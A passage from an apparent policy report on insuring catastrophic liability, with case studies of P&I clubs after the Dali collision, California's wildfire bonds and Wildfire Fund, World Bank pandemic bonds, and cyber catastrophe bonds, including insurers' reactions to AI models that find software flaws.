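The bought reinsurance pays about 96% of the loss. The clubs bear some of that share through Hydra, but even if Hydra bore another $100 million or so, the clubs' share would be only about 7%. The federal settlement alone was enough to use up the first two layers. The Dali is therefore good evidence that the pool can attract a lot of outside money, but much weaker evidence about whether members would pay a large call.

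A reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay, as Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*. Without their reserves, the clubs might have had to make the first overspill call, even though the loss was still within the reinsured layers. About $300 million of the overspill cover remains, and Gallagher expects the loss to grow.

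The settlements still leave much of the damage unpaid. Maryland officials expect the new bridge to cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal. The state has received $2.6 billion from its own insurer and the shipowners, which leaves a gap of at least $1.7 billion, and federal taxpayers are initially covering the rebuilding costs. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) notes that the state considered the available insurance limits before it settled. The settlements totaled just under the $3.1 billion of reinsured cover, so the amount of cover probably influenced the settlement, as did the risk that a court would accept the $43.7 million cap.

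### Why members pay

A club can cancel the cover of a member who doesn't pay a call. If an owner leaves while the club may still make an overspill call, Gard can demand a guarantee for the owner's likely share. Until it receives the guarantee, it will not pay any of that owner's claims, on any ship and from any year. An owner with a few open claims would usually lose more by refusing than by paying.

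A ship without insurance also has trouble trading. International conventions on fuel spills and wreck removal require most large ships to carry certificates of insurance, and a 2009 European Union directive allows member states to expel a ship that cannot prove it has cover. The certificates also let victims claim directly from the insurer. Otherwise, many clubs reimburse a member only after the member has paid the claim, and in 1990 Britain's House of Lords let two clubs use such a clause to avoid paying when the shipowners were insolvent.

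Owners who lose their cover have few other places to get it, since the twelve clubs insure most of the world's fleet and deal with one another every year. The clubs also have a reason to pay their share of one another's claims, because a club that refused could hardly expect help if one of its own members' ships hit a bridge.

These are good reasons to expect a solvent owner to pay a modest call. They are weaker if the call is large and shipping is in a slump, because an owner about to go bankrupt has little use for future cover. Gallagher thinks the clubs could absorb an overspill claim, though some more easily than others.

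### Conditions for copying the clubs

Some proposals would model an AI industry pool on these clubs. How well the model would work in another industry depends on whether that industry shares the following features.

- There are many members. Spread over most of the world's ships, a call of $4.7 billion costs the owner of a very large ship less than half a million dollars. Five companies sharing it equally would owe $940 million each.
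- Accidents are mostly independent. The Dali's loose wire did not stop other ships from earning money, so their owners could have paid a call. After Fukushima, by contrast, Japan's other reactors shut down just as their owners had to start contributing. A pool also fails if one cause can produce many accidents in the same year, which is why reinsurers limit their cover for cyberattacks on ships.
- The insurers have long records. Clubs see enough ordinary claims to charge different rates for tankers, container ships and cruise ships. Records help much less with the highest layers. Reinsurers set their prices for 2026 on the assumption that the Dali would cost $1.5 billion, little more than half the current figure, as Araullo reports in *Baltimore bridge loss balloons to $2.8 billion as it rewrites marine record*. Before the Dali, the price of those layers depended mostly on what it cost reinsurers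 to tie up their capital, because no loss had ever reached them.
- Members need to stay in. An uninsured shipowner cannot easily use major ports, so the threat of expulsion matters even to an owner who expects no accidents.
- The law limits liability. Most shipping claims stay far below the top of the tower, partly because conventions cap what owners owe and courts reject many purely economic losses. This makes the risk easier to insure, but part of the saving comes from people like Baltimore's dockworkers, who bear their own losses. Without such limits, a pool of the same size would run out of money sooner.

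## California wildfires: a utility's liability bond and a shared fund

California's way of paying for wildfires started by power lines comes closer than any other arrangement to what an AI developer would need. Unlike reactor operators and shipowners, the state's electric utilities had no large group with which to share their largest losses, and no legal limit on what they owed, when their lines began to start very large fires. Three companies supply about three-quarters of the state's electricity: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. In 2018 PG&E became the first company to pass part of its own liability for harm to the public to catastrophe bond investors. It was bankrupt within months, and the state then created a fund that all three companies share.

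### Liability without negligence

California's constitution requires just compensation when private property is taken or damaged for public use. Courts have applied this rule, known as inverse condemnation, to electric utilities because the utilities hold a monopoly from the state and provide a public service. If a utility's equipment was a significant cause of a fire, the utility must pay for all the property the fire destroyed, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Property insurers can use the same rule to recover what they paid policyholders.

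The courts reasoned that a utility can spread the cost over all its customers by raising rates. But the California Public Utilities Commission must approve any increase, and it first asks whether the company ran its system prudently. San Diego Gas & Electric had to pay $2.4 billion for fires in 2007, according to *Financing Third Party Wildfire Damages* (Kousky, Greig and Lingle, 2019), a Wharton report partly funded by Edison's parent company. In 2015 the utility asked to recover $379 million of this from customers, and the commission rejected the entire request. A court can therefore make a utility pay without considering whether it was careless, and shareholders can be left with the bill if the commission decides that it was.

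Inverse condemnation is a very strict form of liability, the kind under which Shavell's judgment-proof problem is worst. It also makes the loss hard to insure, because an insurer has to predict both the fire and whose wire will start it. The commission has since suggested changing the rule or capping some kinds of damages, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways from the California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report*.

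### Cal Phoenix Re

By the summer of 2018, PG&E badly needed more cover. Investigators had traced 16 northern California fires since the previous October to its equipment, and the company had taken a $2.5 billion charge for 14 fires, according to GlobalCapital's *PG&E uses cat bond as California wrestles with fire liability*.

In August PG&E obtained $200 million of three-year cover from Cal Phoenix Re, a special purpose vehicle in Bermuda. According to Artemis' *PG&E secures first wildfire indemnity corporate cat bond at $200m*, this was the first catastrophe bond to cover wildfire alone, the first to cover a company's liability for damage to other people's property, and the first to give a company outside insurance an indemnity trigger.

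PG&E was covered through two intermediaries. Investors' money backed a contract between Cal Phoenix Re and a reinsurer, Tokio Millennium Re. The reinsurer covered Energy Insurance Mutual, which belongs to energy companies, and the mutual covered PG&E. This chain made the indemnity trigger possible because each contract was ordinary insurance that paid for an actual loss. A parametric trigger would have been very hard to write because instruments that record where a fire burned can't establish who is liable for it. The bond therefore paid according to what PG&E owed, including some of the cost of fighting the claims.

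The layer ran from $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion of wildfire liability in a year, according to Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*. The bond supplied $200 million of that $500 million, or 40%, so if PG&E had owed $1.5 billion, investors would have lost $100 million. A fire counted toward the total only if its cost passed a minimum.

AIR Worldwide put the chance of any payout at 1.35% a year, or about once in 74 years, and the expected loss at 1.01%. This required estimating how fires spread, which is ordinary catastrophe modelling, but also how often PG&E's equipment would start them and how much the courts would award, which had little precedent. The estimate also looks low given PG&E's recent history. The $2.5 billion charge was for fires that had mostly burned within a few weeks of each other in 2017, and a repeat of that season would probably have exhausted the layer.

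### What the cover cost

PG&E first offered investors a coupon of 6% to 6.5%. They insisted on 7.5%, and a plan to increase the bond to $225 million failed. That coupon was about 7.4 times the expected loss, while the yearly average multiple for property bonds had stayed below four since 2012. Investors evidently did not trust the model much, or wanted to be paid for legal risks that it left out.

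The coupon was only part of what PG&E paid. Its bankruptcy papers disclosed a premium of $26.8 million.

| | Dollars a year | Share of the $200 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled expected loss | $2.0 million | 1.01% |
| Coupon paid to investors | $15.0 million | 7.5% |
| Premium paid by PG&E | $26.8 million | 13.4% |

Artemis' *PG&E's wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium* attributes the difference of nearly $12 million between the yearly premium and the investors' yearly coupons to the reinsurer, the mutual and the other firms that had to earn something from the deal. The Insurer's *PG&E paid a mere $27mn for totalled $200mn cat bond* also gives $27 million but does not call it yearly. Artemis is probably right, since three years of coupons alone would have come to $45 million. If so, PG&E agreed to pay 13 times the modelled loss, and almost half of the price went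 to the firms between it and the investors.

Even so, the bond was much cheaper than PG&E's other coverage. Kousky and colleagues report that PG&E paid about 25% of the limit for wildfire insurance in 2018/19, up from 6% or 7% a year earlier. One Berkshire Hathaway company charged $136.5 million a year for its share of the coverage.

In October 2018 Sempra, the parent of San Diego Gas & Electric, sold a similar bond for $125 million with a 4% coupon. It covered most of the layer of losses between $1.325 billion and $1.465 billion, and Sempra kept the remaining $15 million of risk. Investors therefore charged Sempra much less than PG&E for a layer that started at about the same level of losses. They may have been rewarding San Diego Gas & Electric's heavy spending on fire prevention after 2007, but its network is also far smaller than PG&E's, so it has fewer chances to start a fire.

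### The Camp Fire

On 8 November 2018, three months after PG&E sold its bond, a worn metal hook broke on one of its transmission lines in the hills of northern California. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, including most of those in the town of Paradise.

PG&E had about $1.4 billion of liability cover for the year, including the bond. Its potential liability for the 2018 fires was as much as $15 billion, on top of what it owed for the 2017 fires. It filed for bankruptcy at the end of January 2019.

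Brokers marked the bond down in November 2018, right after the fire. State investigators named PG&E's line as the cause in May 2019, and Artemis then reported that the market expected a total loss. Most funds had written off their holdings by then. Investors could be confident so early because the damage was around ten times the attachment point, so they didn't need to know the exact amount.

A smaller fire would have left the investors waiting much longer. PG&E's Kincade fire of October 2019 will cost it about $1.3 billion, just enough to enter the layer. The company did not finish paying the first $1 billion until February 2025, more than five years after the fire. The trust that holds a bond's collateral can keep it for only a limited time after the bond's term. If the claims take longer to settle, the investors may get their money back even though the loss eventually reaches their layer.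 Lawsuits over an AI system's role in an accident could easily take as long.

PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, after agreeing to pay $25.5 billion for its fires of 2015, 2017 and 2018. Insurers and the investors who had bought insurers' claims received $11 billion, local governments $1 billion, and a trust for individual victims $13.5 billion. Half of the trust's money came in PG&E shares, so victims' compensation depended on the company's share price. The trust has paid victims roughly 70% of what it judged their claims to be worth.

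The bond covered less than 1% of that settlement, and the money went into PG&E's insurance rather than to the victims, who had to pursue their claims in bankruptcy court. The bond was a very good purchase for PG&E, but it made almost no difference to whether the company could pay those claims.

### Why a utility needs several layers

Kousky and colleagues wrote their report just after the bankruptcy and recommended a tower ordered much like Jamaica's, with a reserve at the bottom and then insurance or an industry pool. Catastrophe bonds would be at the top because capital markets have more money than insurers do.

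PG&E's tower already had roughly this structure, but it covered far too little. Its bond was meant for a rare, extreme loss, but it began to pay at less than a tenth of the actual loss. Adding more bonds would have been difficult at the time. Kousky and colleagues found that investors had almost lost interest in utilities' wildfire liability by early 2019, and experts disagreed about whether they would return. A few returned in 2020, when Sempra sold another bond and Los Angeles's city-owned utility sold its first, but both bonds were small.

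A pool would be small, with only three large companies to join it. Utilities in other states did not want to share a risk created by California's courts. If one of the three started a big fire nearly every year, members would mostly be taking turns paying for one another's fires, while also covering the pool's running costs. Kousky and colleagues thought contributions should vary with risk, but they expected arguments about how much credit a utility should get for its safety work.

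Unlike most companies, utilities can charge their customers for a loss after it happens. Hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 emptied Florida Power & Light's storm reserve. The company asked to collect $1.7 billion from customers, and the state's regulator allowed $1.13 billion, which the company raised by selling bonds. Customers repaid the bonds through a charge of about $1 a month for 12 years. Investors accept low interest rates on such bonds because a monopoly's customers cannot leave. An AI developer that added a disaster charge to its prices would lose business to its competitors unless they all had to add one.

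### The Wildfire Fund

In July 2019, in response to PG&E's bankruptcy, California's legislature passed AB 1054, which created the California Wildfire Fund. Utilities share the fund, and their customers pay for much of it. A utility pays the first $1 billion of a year's wildfire claims, and the fund reimburses it for the rest.

The law gave the fund about $21 billion of capacity. The three companies' shareholders supply $10.5 billion: $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. Customers supply the rest through a charge on their bills. According to the California Catastrophe Response Council's *CA Catastrophe Response Council Meeting Materials August 6 2026* (2026), the charge raises $902.4 million a year from about 11.5 million customers, or about $78 each, and runs until 2036. The state lent $2 billion to start the fund, which repaid the loan by April 2023.

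Unlike the reactor operators' pool, the fund collects much of its money before a loss. It can also borrow against future customer charges if it runs short.

Before reimbursing a utility, the fund checks that the company settled its claims with "reasonable business judgment". By June 2026 the fund had paid $1.13 billion, all to PG&E, including about $1 billion for the Dixie fire of 2021. Because the Kincade fire started while PG&E was bankrupt, the law limits the fund to paying 40% of any claim from that fire. PG&E expects to owe $325 million above its retention for Kincade, of which the fund will reimburse $130 million.

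### What a careless utility has to repay

After the fund pays, the Public Utilities Commission reviews whether the utility ran its system prudently. The utility has to repay some or all of the money only if it did not.

Each year a utility can apply to the state for a safety certificate. The requirements include an approved fire-prevention plan, a safety committee on the company's board, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. In the later review, the commission presumes that a certificate holder acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt.

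The certificate also caps a utility's repayments over any three years at 20% of the shareholders' equity in its transmission and distribution network. For a utility with $20 billion of such equity, the cap would be $4 billion. If it carelessly started a $15 billion fire, it would pay the first $1 billion and repay the pool $4 billion, and the pool would bear the other $10 billion. The cap does not apply to a utility that had no certificate or that showed conscious or willful disregard for safety.

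The law thus keeps a careless utility solvent and in return lets the state examine its precautions before any fire. This exchange is reasonable if the examination is good, but most of the conditions concern plans and management, so a company can meet them while its equipment is in poor condition. Southern California Edison held a certificate when its lines started the Eaton fire.

The review is also slow. PG&E did not apply for a decision on the Kincade and Dixie fires until November 2025, six years after the first and four after the second. The commission's proposed decision was due on 13 November 2026, and it could take another six months. The repayment could range from zero to the full amount the fund has paid. Many of the managers responsible will have left by the time shareholders learn the amount.

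### The Eaton fire

On 7 January 2025, a fire started in Eaton Canyon above Altadena, near Los Angeles, during a severe windstorm. It killed 19 people, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026), and destroyed about 9,400 structures. In August 2026, Los Angeles County's investigators concluded that glowing material had fallen from Edison's transmission towers into dry vegetation, according to Law360's *Edison Equip. Sparked Eaton Fire, LA County Report Finds*.

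Edison could qualify for the fund before that finding because, under the law, a fire also counts if someone blames a utility for it, the utility settles the claim, and a court dismisses the case. Edison settled one such claim in September 2025, 11 months before the investigators published their report. This rule is useful for any fund that covers accidents whose cause is hard to prove. But it lets the company start the payout itself, so somebody needs to check the settlements afterwards.

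The company then opened a programme that offers victims a settlement without a lawsuit. By July 2026 it had offered more than $743 million and paid $314 million, and an offer took about 35 days on average, according to Insurance Journal's *California Utility Has Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). The fund has agreed to advance money to Edison so that the company can settle early without expensive borrowing. Many victims have sued instead. In October about 2,000 lawsuits with 38,000 plaintiffs were pending, according to DiGangi's *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'* (2026), and the first jury trial is due in January 2027.

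Edison says it cannot estimate the total. Property insurers' losses are the best starting point, because insurers can also claim against Edison. By March 2026 they had paid about $8.0 billion for the Eaton fire, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026). The highest estimate the fund's administrator lists is $22.8 billion, from an actuary at the consultancy Milliman.

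Two insurers have settled with Edison for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If the other insurers settle at the same rate, and insurers' share of the total is 43%, as it was in PG&E's settlement, Edison would owe about $10 billion if insured losses stay at $8 billion and $29 billion if they reach Milliman's upper figure. This crude calculation relies on one earlier case, but it gives an idea of how uncertain the bill is nearly two years after the fire.

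The fund could pay the first sum but not the second. At the end of June 2026 it had $15.1 billion of assets, or $14.1 billion after subtracting what it owed. Customers and shareholders are expected to add about $9.5 billion by the end of 2035, though borrowing against that money would cost interest. The fund had not yet paid anything for the Eaton fire. Its administrator thinks the claims may well exceed the fund's capacity, so a single fire could use up what three companies and their customers were to contribute over 16 years.

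### The 2025 extension

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 254, which reserved the shared fund's original money for fires that had already happened and created a second account for later ones.

| | Original account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Fires covered | July 2019 to 19 September 2025 | After 19 September 2025 |
| Capacity | About $21 billion | Up to $18 billion |
| From shareholders | $10.5 billion | $5.1 billion in yearly payments from 2029 to 2045, and $3.9 billion more if needed |
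| From customers | A charge on bills until 2036 | $9 billion from extending the charge to 2045 |
| Assets in June 2026 | $15.1 billion | None |

All three companies have joined, but the new account is not yet active. It will lapse unless the administrator activates it by the end of 2028. If a utility started another fire like Eaton this winter, the account would have to borrow against payments that begin in 2029 and 2036. Any money left in the original account will pass to the new one, though there may be none.

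The new account is probably too small as well. A study that the same law required found that a fund would need $36 billion, twice what the account can raise, to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The rating agency S&P cut Southern California Edison to the lowest investment grade in September 2025, largely because the fund was smaller than S&P had expected, according to United Policyholders' *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund*. In October 2026 the chief executive of Edison's parent company complained that lawmakers had put off further reform until 2027.

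Customers may not accept a much larger charge. The same study found that households served by the three companies pay two to three times the national average for electricity, and that wildfire costs take a much larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones.

### Later wildfire bonds cover property

Investors have kept buying wildfire bonds, but mainly from property insurers. The California FAIR Plan, which insures homes that other companies turn down, has paid policyholders nearly $3.5 billion for the simultaneous Eaton and Palisades fires. It has since sponsored a $750 million catastrophe bond, Golden Bear Re. The bond is nearly four times the size of PG&E's, but it covers what the FAIR Plan owes its own policyholders, not anyone's liability for starting a fire.

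This difference makes property bonds much easier to settle. Mercury, a California insurer, had a small private bond called Randolph Re, which had paid out part of its principal by about July 2025, six months after the fires. Mercury only had to add up what it had paid its customers, whatever had caused the fire. Artemis reported that dealers were offering 5 cents on the dollar for the remaining $25.25 million of principal, because they expected most of it to be lost too. Sales of such bonds show that investors will take on California wildfire risk. They are much weaker evidence that investors would again take on a company's liability for starting a fire, which is the kind of risk they would bear under the proposed bonds for AI developers.

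## Pandemic and cyber bonds: when a catastrophe bond pays

PG&E's investors had little to argue about, because the Camp Fire was so large. Most disasters are less clear-cut, so whether a bond pays depends on how the contract defines the disaster. Investors have bought catastrophe bonds on pandemics and cyberattacks, but a good definition is hard to write for these risks because their records are short.

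### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and most foreign help came late. The World Bank responded by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries. In June, the World Bank (2017) announced that investors had bought $320 million of three-year bonds for the facility and taken on another $105 million of the same risk through swaps, which are private contracts. Donor governments paid the premiums and funded a smaller "cash window", which a committee could spend at its discretion.

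| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Coupon above LIBOR, a bank lending rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Modelled chance of any payout in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |

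These coupons were high, but so was the risk. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* puts the investors' margins at 6.9% and 11.5%, only about 1.9 and 1.5 times the modelled expected losses. The same multiple is 2.7 for Jamaica's current storm bond and 7.4 for PG&E's wildfire bond.

There was also a little history to check the model against. *Consider inequality*, a paper on the effects of COVID-19, notes as a criticism that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions for a payout. That is about one payout every seven years, which is not far from AIR Worldwide's estimate.

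### The trigger conditions

The prospectus ran to 386 pages and set different thresholds for different diseases. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold at once:

- at least 250 cases on a rolling count
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- confirmation of more than 20% of the reported cases
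- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the borrowing countries, as calculated by AIR from World Health Organization data.

Class A had a higher threshold of 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance. Even if a coronavirus met that threshold, Class A investors could lose no more than 16.67% of their principal, because the rest of Class A covered only flu.

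The growth condition caused the most trouble. Meenan explains in *The future of pandemic financing* that it required new cases to accelerate over a 12-week period, and AIR then needed two more weeks for the calculation. Early case counts fluctuate, so a long period measures growth more reliably, but an epidemic can spread widely in 12 weeks.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, thinks the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Meenan agrees that the growth condition made the cover cheaper but doubts that investors asked for it, because a complicated trigger is harder for them to price.

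### Ebola in Congo

Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By December, confirmed deaths had passed the level at which Class B investors would lose 30% of their principal. By June 2019, nearly 1,400 people had died, enough for a 60% loss, or $57 million from the bonds alone.

The contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Center for Global Development points out that the virus crossed into Uganda but killed only a few people there. The outbreak killed almost 2,300 people in Congo, but the bonds paid nothing.

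The trigger required deaths abroad as evidence that an outbreak was spreading internationally, but those deaths were a poor measure of how much help Congo needed. The better Uganda contained the virus, the less likely Congo was to receive any money. The Center for Global Development adds that some deaths may have gone unrecorded. A trigger that relies on official counts works worst where health services are weakest, which is where the facility was meant to help.

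The cash window paid $50 million for this outbreak, close to what the bonds would have provided, and $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said in 2017 that at the first case of Ebola there would be "a bunch of cash that will go right out". His description was fair for the cash window, which was the smaller part of the facility, but misleading for the bonds.

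### COVID-19

The coronavirus passed the death threshold in China early in 2020, and by 27 February Iran had reported 26 deaths, enough to meet the condition on international spread. On 2 March some dealers' price sheets showed bids for Class B bonds as low as 5 cents on the dollar, because traders already thought a total loss very likely.

The bonds still could not pay, because 12 weeks had not passed. AIR's first growth calculation, in early April, gave a negative result. The formula counted only countries that borrow from the Bank, and Artemis suggests that falling case numbers in China, one of those borrowers, may have pulled the figure down. A second calculation, announced on 17 April, showed that the growth condition had been met since 31 March. By the time of that announcement, COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people, and more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization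 declared a pandemic.

| | Cover | Share lost | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds and swaps | $275 million | 16.67% | $45.84 million |
| Class B bonds and swaps | $150 million | 100% | $150 million |
| Total | $425 million | 46% | $195.84 million |

Investors kept more than half of the money at stake during the worst pandemic in a century. The Bank divided the payout among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and finished transferring it by the end of September.

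The timing looks better when judged by cases in the poorest countries. The Bank notes that they had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the conditions were met. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so the danger was clear well before April. Meenan adds that a slightly different path of reported cases could easily have meant the trigger was never met.

### Whether the pandemic bonds were worth buying

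The Bank's simplest defence is that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the facility received $195.84 million. That gain was partly luck. If the swaps were as risky as the bonds, the average payout expected at the start, based on AIR's model, was about $21 million a year, or $64 million over three years. That is about 60 cents for each dollar of premium.

Such a price makes sense for a buyer that could not raise money after a disaster, but the World Bank could raise it. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the Bank planned to spend $160 billion over 15 months in response to COVID-19, more than 800 times what the insurance paid. Jonas argues that governments that can borrow should do so before buying insurance. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, privately called the scheme "a dumb idea" and compared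 it to insuring a toaster.

Kim replied that the facility had raised as much as it could at the time and public money had not been a reliable source of emergency funds. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re, which helped design the bonds, defended the coupons as a fair price for the risk. The low multiples support his view. Together, bond investors earned $96 million in interest but lost $132.5 million of principal, a net loss of $36.5 million.

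Jonas seems right about the World Bank, but the argument is weaker for a private company. A firm that had just caused a disaster might be unable to borrow at any price, so cover bought in advance could be worth far more to it than the average payout.

The bonds were also less useful to investors than they had hoped. Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market, but COVID-19 hit the bonds and the stock market at once. One fund manager who had held the bonds told Bloomberg that a new series would have needed to exclude COVID-19.

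The Bank let the insurance lapse when the bonds matured in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* disagreed with that decision, arguing that the world needed more advance funding for outbreaks. Swiss Re and Munich Re said that a second attempt could build on the first. Meenan advises that any new attempt start with a simple trigger and add detail later.

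### The market for cyber bonds

Cyber bonds cover insurers rather than the companies that hackers attack. Insurers sell cyber policies to thousands of firms that use the same software and cloud services, so one failure could produce claims on a large share of those policies at once. This is called accumulation risk. According to the investment manager Man Group, cyber insurance premiums grew from $3.9 billion in 2017 to about $15.3 billion in 2024.

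Beazley, a British insurer, announced the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. It was worth $45 million and would pay out if claims from an attack exceeded $300 million, according to ITPro's *UK insurer announces ‘world-first’ cyber catastrophe bond*. That November, AXIS sold a two-year bond under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large investors resell securities to one another. Investors were to receive 9.75% a year above the return on a Treasury fund, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Chubb, Swiss Re and Hannover Re have also sponsored cyber bonds.

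The cyber bond market is still small. By the end of 2025, Beazley had sold more than $800 million of Rule 144A cyber bonds in four issues. The first, worth $140 million, was due to mature in January 2026. If the other three are still running, they provide roughly $700 million of cover. Other sponsors' bonds would add to this, but even a total of $1 billion would be less than a tenth of one year's cyber premiums.

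### What counts as one cyber event

Most of these bonds have an indemnity trigger and cover losses from a single event. Swiss Re's Matterhorn Re uses an index instead and pays on industry losses between $9 billion and $11.5 billion.

The start and end of a cyber event are harder to define than those of a hurricane. Beazley's first Rule 144A bond covered part of its losses between $500 million and $800 million from one event. Suppose criminals used a single software flaw for two months and cost Beazley $900 million. Investors would lose everything if this counted as one event, but nothing if it counted as three attacks of $300 million each, because each loss would be below $500 million.

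The Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, found that early cyber bonds differed in the causes they covered, the time limits they set and the damage they counted. The wording of their exclusions for war and critical infrastructure failures also varied. These differences could lead to disputes after a loss.

The exclusions also limit how much the bond covers. An attack by a hostile state or a long failure of the electricity grid could cause some of the worst cyber losses, and if the bond excludes them, the sponsor has to find another way to pay. A war exclusion can also be slow to apply, because somebody has to establish who was behind the attack.

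### Why cyber bonds cost so much

Investors have charged far more for cyber risk than they did for pandemic risk. The table gives Artemis's figures for the expected loss and spread (the yearly return above the safe rate) of Beazley's Rule 144A bonds.

| Bond | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First issue, covering 2024 and 2025 | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| May 2024 | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
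| September 2024 | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| Late 2025, Class A | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Late 2025, Class C | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Multiples tend to be high when the expected loss is small, since investors want some minimum return for tying up their money. But that explains only part of the gap. In the first issue, investors asked for almost 12 percentage points a year above the expected loss, compared with the less than four they had accepted for the pandemic bonds.

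The Geneva Association attributes the high price partly to the novelty of cyber bonds, but the pandemic bonds were new too. A better explanation may be that investors could compare the pandemic model with past outbreaks. Investors in the cyber bonds had to accept that a $500 million loss to Beazley would occur about once in 58 years, a period longer than cyber insurance has existed. They also had to trust Beazley's choice of customers and its handling of claims, whereas the pandemic bonds relied on publicly available data.

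By late 2025, spreads had fallen. The Royal Gazette reports that strong demand let Beazley increase its latest issue from $200 million to $300 million, with spreads of 7%, 9% and 10.5% on its three classes. Investors in Class C accepted a lower spread than investors in the first issue, despite a higher expected loss.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Cyber bonds are meant to cover failures like this that hit many firms at once, though this one was an accident rather than an attack.

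Bondholders do not seem to have lost any principal because of the outage. When Artemis reported on Beazley's plans for 2026, it still gave the size of the bond that covered 2024 as the full $140 million.

Prices hardly moved either. Beazley returned to the market in September 2024 seeking $75 million. Artemis reports that it raised its target to $200 million and then higher. The spread settled at the top of the range Beazley had first offered. The multiple rose about 8%, from 10.5 in May to 11.3, and part of that rise may only reflect the lower expected loss.

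The CrowdStrike outage was an easy test in some ways. It had one obvious cause and a known starting time, and CrowdStrike was trying to fix it from the first hour. Attackers would try to hide the cause and prolong the damage. The outage is therefore weak evidence of how the bonds would perform in a long attack, or in one whose boundaries the parties disputed.

### AI models that find software flaws

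In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding unknown software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic gave technology and security firms access so they could fix the flaws before criminals found them.

Insurers disagreed about what this meant for them. Arch's chief executive warned that losses could become faster, larger and more systemic, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026). Jim Williamson, who runs Everest, thought the media had exaggerated. In Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026), he said the arms race between attackers and defenders was much the same as before AI.

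In *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026), the modelling firm CyberCube asked how wrong an insurer could be over the 12 months before it can change its prices. Bond investors are in a worse position because their money can be committed for two years or more. Those who bought Beazley's bonds in late 2025 relied on estimates made before Mythos appeared. They could try to sell, but the Geneva Association found that few cyber bonds change hands after issue.

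Man Group argued in July that high attachment points and cover for single events should protect existing bonds, as reported by Willard (2026) in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*. Man Group has promoted cyber bonds as an investment, so it has reason to be optimistic. Its argument is probably right if AI leads to many more attacks of ordinary size. Ten separate losses of $200 million would cost Beazley $2 billion without triggering a bond that attaches at $600 million per event. Investors would keep their money, but the bond would not help Beazley with those losses. The argument is much less reassuring if attackers use one flaw in very common software against thousands of companies at once.

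No insurer had sold a Rule 144A cyber bond in 2026 by September. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that Brittany Baker of CyberCube attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance and reinsurance market and described AI as a factor for the future. Presumably insurers could buy ordinary reinsurance cheaply enough that they did not need bonds. CyberCube has a commercial interest here, because it modelled the AXIS bond and benefits when insurers issue more such bonds, but later events fit its explanation reasonably well.

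A more direct test came on 21 October, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had used AI models to help find the flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

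It is unclear whether the PHP flaws moved the prices of existing cyber bonds, but they did not stop new issues. On 23 November, Beazley began seeking at least $200 million from a fifth Rule 144A issue, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). The issue's spread will be the first public price for cyber risk since Mythos, and investors who think AI has made a huge loss more likely can demand a higher spread than they did a year earlier.

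### Speed, accuracy and advance payments

The pandemic bonds were designed for speed and objectivity. AIR could decide from published figures within weeks whether they should pay, but in Congo the figures led to the wrong answer. Payouts on Beazley's bonds depend on its actual losses, so the bonds should not miss a large loss from a covered event. But thousands of customers may first have to work out what they lost while their computers were down, and investors may dispute whether the losses came from a single event. PG&E's Kincade fire claims, for example, took more than five years to reach $1 billion. Nobody has yet had to settle a cyber loss large enough to trigger one of these bonds.

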